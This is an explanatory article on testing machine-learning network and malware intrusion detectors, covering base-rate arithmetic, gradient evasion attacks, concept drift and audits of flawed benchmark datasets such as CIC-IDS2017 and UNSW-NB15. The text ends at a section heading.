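# How AI intrusion detectors are tested against adversarial inputs and concept drift

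## How AI intrusion detectors work and how they fail

An intrusion detector watches network traffic or a computer's activity and alerts a person when it finds signs of attack. Some products also cut off the traffic they flag. A firewall applies fixed rules about which connections to let through, whereas a detector examines the traffic that got through or activity inside the network or computer. Research on intrusion detectors began around 1980 with tools to help administrators review computer logs.

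Many detectors still run on rules that experts write by hand. Others use a model trained on examples of traffic or programs. A good score on a test set does not show that such a model will work well in use. An attacker can shape an attack so that the model classifies it as harmless, which is called evasion. Traffic, programs and attacks can also change after training until what the model learned no longer fits them, which is called concept drift. Both problems depend on what the model receives as input, which is usually much less than people expect.

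### From packets to an alert

Suppose a machine on the internet connects to a company's login server and starts guessing passwords. The two machines exchange packets, small units of data that carry addresses, control flags and a piece of the content. A sensor at the edge of the company's network copies the packets and groups those with the same pair of addresses, pair of port numbers and protocol into a record called a flow. Software then summarises the flow as a list of numbers called features. These might include a duration of 2.4 seconds, 31 packets and 4,100 bytes sent, along with averages and extremes for packet size and for the pauses between packets. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) uses four public datasets that supply between 48 and 91 features.

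The detector then puts these numbers on a common scale, and the model turns them into a single score, such as 0.93, where 1 means attack. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.9, this flow produces an alert and joins a security analyst's queue, but at 0.95 it produces no alert. The numbers don't include the content of the packets, so the model has no access to the guessed passwords. An employee who has forgotten a password and tries several times may produce almost the same numbers, and no threshold can separate two flows with identical features.

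Signature detectors, such as the common systems Snort and Suricata, compare traffic with written descriptions of known attacks, such as a telltale string of bytes or more than a set number of login attempts in a minute. They are accurate on the attacks described, but they need constant updating and miss attacks that nobody has described yet. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. This gives it some chance of catching a new attack but also makes it prone to alerts on behaviour that is rare but harmless. A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as attack or harmless, often with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It finds attacks that resemble the labelled ones, but Campos describes the labels as costly, error-prone and impractical to produce at scale.

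Detectors also differ in where they run and what they examine. A network detector monitors traffic at a gateway or router and covers many machines at once. A host detector runs on one computer and reads its logs, processes and file changes, so it can still work when the traffic is encrypted, though it slows the computer somewhat. Malware detectors examine programs. Many extract features from a file without running it (static features), while others run the file in isolation and record what it does.

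### Four measures and one piece of arithmetic

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, which is what an analyst experiences when reviewing alerts. It depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common attacks are.

On a network with 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are attacks, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 99 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 benign flows a day, on average.

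| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flows | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless flows | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All flows | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, so precision is about 1%. Accuracy, the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly, is 99%. A detector that never raised an alert would score 99.99%. If π stands for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, then

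precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Raising d to 100% would add one true alert a day. f would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,000, for half of the alerts to be real.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought this point to the field with the example of a medical test that has the same numbers: the test is 99% accurate, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of the alarms would be real. With 70% detection, the figure would still be 58%. False alarms are the limiting factor, and the anomaly detectors whose published results Axelsson compared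 all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate in that calculation was an estimate, and the result also depends on the unit of counting. One attack can generate thousands of flows, and an analyst who receives them as a single grouped incident has less work than the raw count suggests. But networks have also grown. *BARS* (2026), a paper on reducing false alarms, estimates that a 1% false-positive rate produces around 100,000 false alerts a day on a network with ten million harmless flows.

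Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so a single pair of rates describes the detector at only one threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers like AUROC because they don't have to choose a threshold, but that is a weakness for intrusion detection. For example, a detector that gives its highest scores to one in every thousand harmless flows, and ranks all the attacks immediately below them, has an AUROC of 0.999. On the network in the table, an analyst working down from the highest score would go through about 1,000 false alerts before reaching the first attack.

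Campos therefore prefers measures built on precision, such as the area under the precision–recall curve (recall is another name for the detection rate). *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the false-alarm and detection rates must come from the same detector, at the same threshold, on the same data, a requirement that published comparisons can fail to meet. Otherwise, a lower false-alarm rate may just mean that the detector misses more attacks. None of these measures can correct for a flawed test set, and Campos attributes the near-perfect scores in the literature partly to such flaws.

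### Why intrusion detection is a hard case for machine learning

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning did so well at recommending products, reading printed text and filtering spam, while few organisations used it to detect intrusions on real networks. Part of their answer is that learning algorithms are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples, but anomaly detection uses them to find attacks that resemble nothing in the training data. This assumes that the examples of normal activity are complete enough for anything else to be suspect. On a real network they never are, because traffic varies enormously for innocent reasons, even over short periods.

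Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation, where a shopper can ignore a bad suggestion. A false alert takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Anomaly scores leave what Sommer and Paxson called a semantic gap, because a score marks a flow as unusual without showing whether it is a theft or a new backup schedule. Realistic traffic is hard to obtain for testing because it is full of private information. Attackers also try to get past the detector, a difficulty that is mostly absent from product recommendation.

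Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to pick a narrow target and to understand why a detector gets its results, but they did not conclude that machine learning was useless for intrusion detection. Their argument about resemblance is strongest against anomaly detection. It applies less to a supervised malware classifier, which looks for resemblance to known examples, the sort of task they thought suited machine learning. Their points about the serious consequences of errors and about hostile opponents apply to every detector.

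### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on models by when they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker changes the input but not the model. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, which happens during training, the attacker adds or alters some of the data the model learns from. An anomaly detector that relearns "normal" every week is vulnerable to poisoning because an intruder who increases the volume of stolen data slowly enough can make the detector classify the theft as normal. Axelsson listed that weakness in 2000. Some early examples of both attacks came from computer security. Researchers showed in 2004 that altered messages could get past linear spam filters, and in 2006 that poisoned data could corrupt a system that generated signatures for computer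 worms.

Evasion results mean little unless readers know what the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but testing against one shows the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. For example, the attacker may know which features the detector computes and have similar training data, but not have the model.

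An attacker without access to a model can train a substitute, or surrogate, and use full knowledge of it to craft inputs that may also fool the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured how often this works, using images of handwritten digits. Of the adversarial examples made against a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% and a decision tree 87.42%. Neural networks were more resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples made against other types of model, depending on the type. Because transfer rates vary this much, a test with one badly matched surrogate can make a detector look safer than it is.

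Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using a surrogate model they had trained on the answers to 800 queries. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered inputs, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports using 2,000 queries to train surrogates with more than 100,000 parameters.

Those services answered every query. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) points out that an outsider sees neither a network detector's scores nor its decisions, because the alerts go to the defender. The outsider can still train a surrogate on similar traffic without any queries, which the paper counts among the more practical options. Malware detectors are easier to probe, since anyone who can install a copy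 of the product can test files against it in private.

### How gradient attacks work

The standard white-box attacks use the same mathematics as training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the wrong answer. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the input, has one entry for each feature and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that feature rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of each entry and moving every feature by the same amount:

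x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L).

This is the fast gradient sign method. Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest change the test allows to any feature.

A toy detector with two features, packet rate (x₁) and average packet size (x₂), shows the steps. Both features are on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector is a logistic regression that computes z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 and converts z into a probability of attack, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability rises with packet rate and falls with packet size. An attack flow at (0.7, 0.4) has z = 1.0 and a probability of 0.73, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags it.

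For a true attack, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.73) times the weights (4, −2), or about (−1.08, 0.54). Its signs are (−1, +1), so the attacker increases the loss by sending more slowly and in bigger packets. With ε = 0.2, the altered flow is (0.5, 0.6), z falls to −0.2, and the probability falls to 0.45, so the detector lets the flow pass.

For logistic regression, the method finds the most damaging change the budget allows. The drop in z is always ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this sum grows with the number of features, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. With 78 features of the same average absolute weight, a budget of only 0.02 would lower z by 4.68. On images of 3s and 7s, their logistic regression's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

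Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so tolerating ordinary noise is weak evidence that a detector resists evasion. In the same paper, neural networks trained with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples. A network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training) misclassified 17.9%.

Neural networks are not linear, and the best direction can change as the input moves. Projected gradient descent therefore repeats the method in small steps of size α:

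xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇L)),

where the gradient is computed afresh at each point xᵗ and Π moves any feature that has exceeded its budget back to the limit. In the toy detector, four steps of 0.05 take z from 1.0 through 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 to −0.2, the same place as before, and a fifth step changes nothing because Π undoes it. On a neural network the repetition finds attacks that a single step misses.

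In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this method the usual test. They ran it from as many as 100,000 random starting points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and they trained networks to minimise the loss at the worst point the method could find. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, and their network for small colour photographs kept 46%. The conjecture rests on experiments with images, not a proof, but it gives a reason to distrust a detector tested only with the single-step method. NIST notes that many defences in this field have passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

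These formulas operate on the lists of numbers (feature space), but an attacker has to work with real packets and programs (problem space). There, a packet count must be a whole number, features depend on one another, and a flood attack that slows down too much may no longer work as a flood. NIST reports that methods borrowed from work on images often produce inputs that no real traffic could match.

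### Concept drift

A model can go out of date even if no attacker knows anything about it. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, defines drift as a change over time in the joint distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each combination of input features x and label y occurs. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) distinguishes three pure cases of drift.

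In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the features, stays the same. For example, a company that moves its meetings to video suddenly has many long, heavy flows, but such flows are no more likely to be attacks than before. Covariate shift is also called virtual drift, because the ideal boundary between attack and harmless traffic has not moved. A detector can still make errors, because a model that saw few such flows in training may have drawn its own boundary badly in that region, and nobody would have noticed until the traffic arrived there.

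Prior probability shift is a change in p(y), the proportion of attacks, while attacks and harmless items each look the same as before. Suppose a campaign raises the number of attack flows on the network in the table from 100 a day to 10,000, all of the same kinds as before. The detection and false-positive rates stay the same, so the detector now produces 9,900 true alerts and 9,900 false ones a day. Precision rises from 1% to 50% although the model has not changed, and it falls again when the campaign ends.

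Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of a label given the features. For example, a large encrypted upload to a cloud storage service at night may for years have almost certainly been a backup. If intruders then start sending stolen files to the same service, an upload with the same features is quite likely to be theft. The boundary between benign and malicious traffic has moved, so even a model that learned the old boundary well will misclassify some flows.

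In real data, these cases usually occur together. In *ADAPT*, a paper on malware detection, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) follow the security research convention of calling them all concept drift, because they can rarely be told apart in a finite sample. They estimated changes in p(x) and p(y|x) over the first year of testing on two sets of Android apps, and both kinds of change grew. Detection also got worse on both sets, but it consistently followed the estimated drift on only one, so the size of a shift does not reliably predict how much detection will worsen.

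Drift and evasion call for different tests, and a detector can pass either one and fail the other. In evasion, an attacker deliberately changes a particular attack, so a tester looks for the change that best avoids detection within stated limits. Drift affects a whole population of traffic or programs. To test for it, a tester trains the detector on older data and measures its performance on newer data.

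Evasion and drift become harder to tell apart once attackers respond to detectors. A malware author who compresses a program to get it past a scanner is practising evasion. If the trick works and hundreds of others copy it, next year's malware will look different from this year's, and the change will appear as drift in a test that sorts files by date. Alam and colleagues list such adaptation, through obfuscation, packing and new attack strategies, among the main causes of drift in malware. They also found that the models they tested lost more confidence on malware than on harmless apps. A drop in accuracy over time therefore reflects both the ordinary ageing of software and attackers' adaptation to detectors, and researchers cannot tell from the dates alone how much each contributes.

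Retraining a detector can also weaken adversarial attacks, because an attacker who tunes an attack to the January model may face a different one in March. In experiments by elShehaby and Matrawy, continual retraining weakened gradient attacks even though the new data contained no adversarial examples. However, retraining needs correct labels, and malware labels often arrive late because analysts are scarce and automated analysis has long queues. Successful evasions are especially hard to label because they raise no alert, so nobody has a reason to examine the file.

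## The standard test data, from CIC-IDS2017 to UNSW-NB15

Most researchers get around the shortage of labels by testing on staged traffic, where they know which flows are attacks because the attacks were launched deliberately. Two public datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, dominate this work. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (NIDS stands for network intrusion detection system), Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) counted 3,264 citations for the paper behind CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and 2,817 for UNSW-NB15. Many of the field's near-perfect scores come from these datasets.

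### How researchers stage the traffic

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built CIC-IDS2017 on a test network of 14 hosts. Software agents modelled on the behaviour of 25 people browsed the web, sent email and transferred files. The researchers launched attacks on a schedule, including password guessing, port scans, botnet traffic and several kinds of denial of service, which overloads a server until it stops responding. A program called CICFlowMeter turned the recorded packets into about 2.8 million flows with around 80 features each. The researchers labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker's address and a victim's address during that attack's scheduled time.

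UNSW-NB15, from 2015, has about 2.5 million flows and nine types of attack. It combines preset attacks from a commercial traffic generator with harmless traffic from a separate practice network.

Real traffic would make a better test, but little of it is available with labels, for reasons that *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 public datasets by Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), explains. Removing private information makes the data useless for detectors that examine content. Labelling is harder still. Even experts may struggle to decide whether a flow was an attack, detection tools can contradict one another, and an infected computer still produces plenty of legitimate traffic. Nor can researchers crowdsource the work, as they do for everyday photographs. Goldschmidt and Chudá doubt, though, that scarcity is still the main problem. They argue that plenty of datasets now exist, but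 researchers are largely unaware of them and of how to use them properly.

### Errors in the flows and labels

Staging the attacks is supposed to make the labels certain. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) checked this for CIC-IDS2017 by examining the recorded packets and CICFlowMeter's source code.

They found that the program mishandled the end of connections. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, each side sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished sending, and the connection closes only after both have done so. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. The few packets that followed, usually an acknowledgement and the second FIN, became a new flow with the same label as the original. These extra flows made up 25.9% of the dataset and contain nothing that identifies an attack.

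The labels were also flawed, because they depended only on addresses and times. A connection counted as an attack even if the attacker never sent any data over it. For example, infected machines in the botnet scenario tried to contact their controller, which rejected two attempts in three. Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows as "attempted". They also found a fault in one denial-of-service tool, Hulk, which was meant to make the server hold connections open but asked it to close them.

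They trained a random forest on 75% of the flows and tested it on the rest, before and after the corrections, counting attempted attacks as harmless. The scores below are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is high only when both are high.

| Class in CIC-IDS2017 | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
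| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average, all classes | – | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average shows none of the effect because the classes that changed most are tiny. Some of the new scores are also based on very few flows. For example, a quarter of the 27 cross-site scripting flows is about seven.

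Before the correction, the model recognised botnet traffic by its reset packets, which indicate a failed connection. Afterwards, the absence of reset packets was an important sign of botnet traffic, so the model was still relying partly on whether a connection had succeeded. The result for the slow denial-of-service class is more encouraging because the model began to use the time between packets, as a human analyst would, although its score barely changed.

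*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the audit to the 2018 successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They found further errors in how the creators had run the attacks, computed the features, documented the data and assigned the labels, and they published corrected data and the labelling code. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports more labelling flaws in the 2017 data. *NetSentry* (2022) notes that two of the attack classes in the 2018 data contain only connection requests and resets. The team discarded that traffic and recorded some of its own.

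The corrections matter much more when models are tested on attack campaigns left out of their training data. A single campaign can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, so a random split tests the model on near-copies of its training data. Campos reproduced the usual result on the original CIC-IDS2017, an F1 of 0.997 with a random split. Campos then held out each campaign in turn, training models on the rest and testing them on the one held out. The best F1 fell to 0.596, with a detection rate of 47%. On Liu and colleagues' corrected version, the same procedure gave an F1 of 0.949 and a detection rate of 91%.

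This was a hard test because the model sometimes had to detect an attack by a tool it had never seen. The comparison between the two versions also makes the correction look slightly better than it is, because Campos kept only successful attacks from the corrected data, and failed connections may well be harder to tell from harmless ones.

Flows still repeat after the labels are corrected. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from a corrected release and removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This left 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with the roughly 159,000 that Engelen and colleagues had counted.

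### Six design flaws in seven datasets

Correcting labels can't add variety to attacks that were all the same, so Flood and colleagues examined what the seven datasets contain. For each of more than 65 attack classes, they grouped the flows by destination port and by bytes sent and received, then looked up an example from each group in the recorded packets to see what had happened. They call the six recurring flaws "bad smells", a software engineering term for signs that a design may be poor.

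| Flaw | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | An attack class repeats the same interaction | One basic scan accounts for 97.8% of the malicious flows in one scenario of CTU-13, a botnet dataset |
| Highly dependent features | A feature unrelated to the attack gives it away | Protocol and time-to-live values alone separate attacks from harmless traffic in UNSW-NB15 with 98% accuracy |
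| Unclear ground truth | Background activity carries an attack label for no stated reason | In ToN-IoT, a dataset of internet-connected devices, 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class are ordinary name look-ups |
| Wrong labels | The label contradicts what the flow does | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 labels whole stages of its infiltration attack as harmless |
| Traffic collapse | The attack fails, so every flow looks alike | The creators of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 aimed a password-guessing attack at a closed port |
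| Artificial diversity | Network faults make identical attacks look different | Bot-IoT, another device dataset, resends over 34% of its TCP packets, against a usual maximum of about 3% |

All seven datasets had questionable design choices. The other one in the audit was ISCX 2012, the predecessor of CIC-IDS2017.

A single feature can be enough to identify an attack in these datasets. Flood and colleagues trained a random forest on one feature at a time and recorded the best F1 for each attack class, which was often 1.0. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the sender's initial TCP window size identifies the Hulk attack almost perfectly. CIC-IDS2017 has the same attack and feature, but a random forest using that feature identified none of its Hulk flows. The first model had learned a property of how the machines were set up in 2018.

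Some of the audit's criteria are subjective, the team did not ask the datasets' creators to check the findings, and one automatic check raised false alarms on about 20% of CTU-13. But the team also ran its general checks on a set of mostly real datasets from other fields, and those checks flagged problems three times as often in the intrusion datasets.

Few researchers who use the data seem to know about this. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers, mostly from leading conferences. Only a few showed any sign that the researchers had examined the recorded packets, and none mentioned that some of the attacks had failed.

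### Two published results tested again

LUCID is a neural network for detecting denial-of-service attacks. It takes ten features from each of the first packets of a flow, so ten packets give a grid of 100 numbers, and it looks for patterns across that grid. The design assumes that details of individual packets help identify an attack.

Flood and colleagues tested that assumption on the denial-of-service traffic in CIC-IDS2017. They gave a random forest only the total TCP size, total packet size and duration of each flow. It detected 99.85% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.40% of the harmless flows, compared with 99.88% and 0.47% for LUCID. Most of the errors from both detectors were failed connections, and the random forest made no errors once the team removed these.

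Every denial-of-service attack in the dataset requested the same web page, the Apache web server's default page. In 97% of the attack flows, the server's response was within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no harmless flow had a response of that size. A detector could do very well on this dataset by learning only that response size, but it would be useless against an attack on any other page.

LUCID may still be better than a random forest on varied traffic, and Flood and colleagues don't say otherwise. The experiment shows only that this dataset gives no reason to prefer it. The failed connections made this harder to notice because they kept the score at 99.7%, which looked like a strong result on a hard problem. Readers would have had more reason to suspect that the task was trivial if the score had been 100%.

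The second re-test covers an evasion attack, the Augmented Jacobian Saliency Map Attack (AJSMA). This white-box attack uses a model's gradients to choose which features of a flow to alter, and follows rules intended to keep the altered flow valid. The original tests used UNSW-NB15.

Flood and colleagues compared AJSMA with an attack that needs no gradients or knowledge of the model. This attack changes the recorded protocol of every attack flow to UDP, the main alternative to TCP, and adjusts the round-trip times to match. It also gives these flows the time-to-live values of harmless traffic (time-to-live limits how many routers a packet may pass through). AJSMA's rules permit these changes.

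| Model under attack | AJSMA's success rate | Success rate of the fixed change |
|---|---|---|
| The neural network whose gradients AJSMA used | 100% | 100% |
| Other neural networks | 79% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 16.6% | 100% |

The fixed change works because the attacked machines in the UNSW-NB15 network ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received harmless traffic, and time-to-live values differ between operating systems. The balance between TCP and UDP also differed between the two kinds of traffic. Disguising those fields removes most of what the models rely on.

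The fixed change is no threat to a real network, because an attack that depends on TCP would stop working over UDP. AJSMA may well be the better method in general, but no attack can exceed 100%, so UNSW-NB15 can't show which of two attacks is stronger. It also can't show that a detector is robust, since a model that withstands AJSMA may fail against a change that takes no skill.

The team got a similar result for a method that adapts a detector to a rare type of attack using only 100 examples. On the original UNSW-NB15, it reached 88.0% accuracy, against 82.0% for an ordinary neural network. After the team removed flows that appeared in several attack classes and features that gave attacks away, the method reached 83.5%, while an ordinary network with longer training reached 84.4%. In another re-test, the drift detector CADE did much worse on most attacks in the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 when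 the timestamps were removed.

### Ten pitfalls in security research

These problems also occur outside network data. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) described ten common pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Six of the papers were about malware detection and four about network intrusion detection. Two reviewers read each paper, a third helped to settle disputes, and they gave the papers' authors the benefit of the doubt. The percentages below, from a shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), count only papers where a pitfall was fully present and the authors had not discussed it.

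| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice, such as future data | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in a laboratory and don't discuss the practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The measures ignore practical needs, such as few false alarms | 33% |
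| Spurious correlations | The model learns an accident of the data instead of the task | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers leave out simpler or competing methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change over time | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test data | 10% |
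| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers interpret results without allowing for how rare attacks are | 10% |

Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls. The reviewers chose the papers as representative examples, so the percentages are not estimates for the whole field. The field's rates may be higher, since these conferences are hard to get into. Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their views. The 49 who replied agreed with 63% of the findings on average, and all accepted that their own paper might have at least one pitfall.

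An experiment with Android malware shows how several pitfalls combine. Researchers often take harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. Arp and colleagues trained a well-known type of detector on such a mixture, and it found 96.4% of the malware, compared with 84.6% when all the apps came from Google's store. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the difference. The detector had partly learned where apps came from, since one of the five features that counted most towards calling an app harmless was the web address of Google's store.

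Their intrusion-detection example is Kitsune, an anomaly detector for networks of small devices. Kitsune computes 115 features for every packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and reproduce unusual data poorly. A final autoencoder combines their results. The test data cover 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices, during which the Mirai botnet infects it.

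For comparison, Arp and colleagues counted the packets in a sliding ten-second window and raised an alarm whenever the count fell outside the range

Q₁ − 1.5·(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5·(Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the counts in clean traffic. Statistics students learn this rule for finding outliers.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives | Detection rate with no false positives |
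|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Counting packets works better because the infection is so conspicuous. Traffic surges when the attack begins after 74 minutes, and all harmless activity appears to stop at the same moment. In a real network, an infection would probably be a tiny part of the traffic, and the packet-count rule might miss it. Kitsune may also be good at finding other attacks, but its success on this recording is no evidence that 13 neural networks are needed. A comparison with a simple rule would have shown this from the start.

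### Testing on another network's data

Models usually do worse on a test network other than the one they were trained on, as expected if they have learned the first network's peculiarities. Campos trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which comes from the same institute and contains largely the same attacks. A random forest detected 68% of the attacks, while XGBoost, another method that combines many decision trees, detected 24%. When trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on CIC-IDS2017, the random forest detected 40% of the attacks, and only 54% of its alerts were real.

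Campos's other figures suggest that the change of network only partly explains why these results are so far below the usual 0.997.

| Test data | Model | F1, trained on the same dataset with a random split | F1, trained on the same dataset without the tested campaign | F1, trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.459 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | – | 0.596 | 0.274 |
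| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | – | 0.767 | 0.776 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | – | 0.580 | 0.381 |

Most of the random forest's drop in performance came from testing it on an unfamiliar campaign on its own network, and moving it to a different network added little. XGBoost had a further large drop when it was moved. The comparison is rough because the tests used somewhat different features and attack classes, but it suggests that a random split hides two separate weaknesses, one with unfamiliar campaigns and one with unfamiliar networks.

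Other work reports similar failures. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which four classifiers with near-perfect accuracy on one dataset of company-style network traffic did no better than chance on others. In industrial networks, moving a model to another dataset lowered its F1 score, averaged over the classes, by up to 30 percentage points. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026), a study of detectors for in-car networks, found that every method did well on the datasets its inventors had used. One method scored 99.81% in balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for attacks and for harmless traffic) on its original dataset but did far worse on two others.

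Some of these drops happen because the datasets have few features in common. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) moved models between UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, which share only seven features, so every model had less information to work with after the move. The random forest was the best model within each dataset, but its performance dropped sharply in both directions.

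A company could also train a detector on its own harmless traffic, which none of these experiments allowed. But it rarely has enough labelled attacks on its own network, so the detector usually has to learn about attacks from other data. Cross-dataset tests are a fair warning that this knowledge may not transfer well.

### What staged data are good for, and whether newer datasets are better

Flood and colleagues don't want researchers to abandon these datasets, because the data includes genuine attack traces and some research doesn't depend on the flawed parts. The team saw little reason to doubt work that used CIC-IDS2017 to study hidden communication channels or to recognise operating systems from their traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá add that comparing detectors fairly requires a fixed dataset, which live traffic can't provide.

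Staging traffic also lets researchers vary one condition at a time, though the standard datasets barely use this advantage. Flood and colleagues regenerated the Hulk attack under 60 combinations of page size and attacker bandwidth. In the original data's most uniform group of flows, 98% of sampled pairs were almost identical, compared with 62% in the new data. Researchers can train a detector on some of these conditions and test it on the others, which is a much better way to check whether it has learned the attack.

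Several newer datasets fix some of these flaws. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) rebuilt the flows of UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 from the original packets with a new program, HERA. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) describes GeNIS, a new dataset built with HERA to avoid the errors of CICFlowMeter. A program that builds flows correctly fixes the first problem Engelen and colleagues found, but it does not make the attacks more varied.

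*NetFlow v3 Datasets* (Luay, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) reissued older datasets, including UNSW-NB15, with a common set of 53 features. This removes one obstacle to testing across datasets, but the traffic is unchanged, so UNSW-NB15 still has its 2015 attacks and telltale mix of operating systems.

In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) review two other sources of test data. ConCap generates traffic with an adjustable mix of attacks, though they warn that generated data can't replace real traffic. MAWIFlow contains real traffic recorded between 2011 and 2021, so it includes natural changes over time that no staged dataset has. But because of privacy rules, it lacks a complete record of which flows were attacks.

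## Evasive Android malware and the dispute over realistic attacks

The switch to UDP that fooled every model Flood and colleagues tested on UNSW-NB15 would break many real attacks. Many published evasion attacks have the same weakness. The researchers alter the numbers that describe an attack without building the packets or program that would produce them. Researchers studying Android malware have gone further and built altered apps that install and start. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could do the same against a network detector and whether real attackers would make the effort.

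### From a list of numbers back to a program

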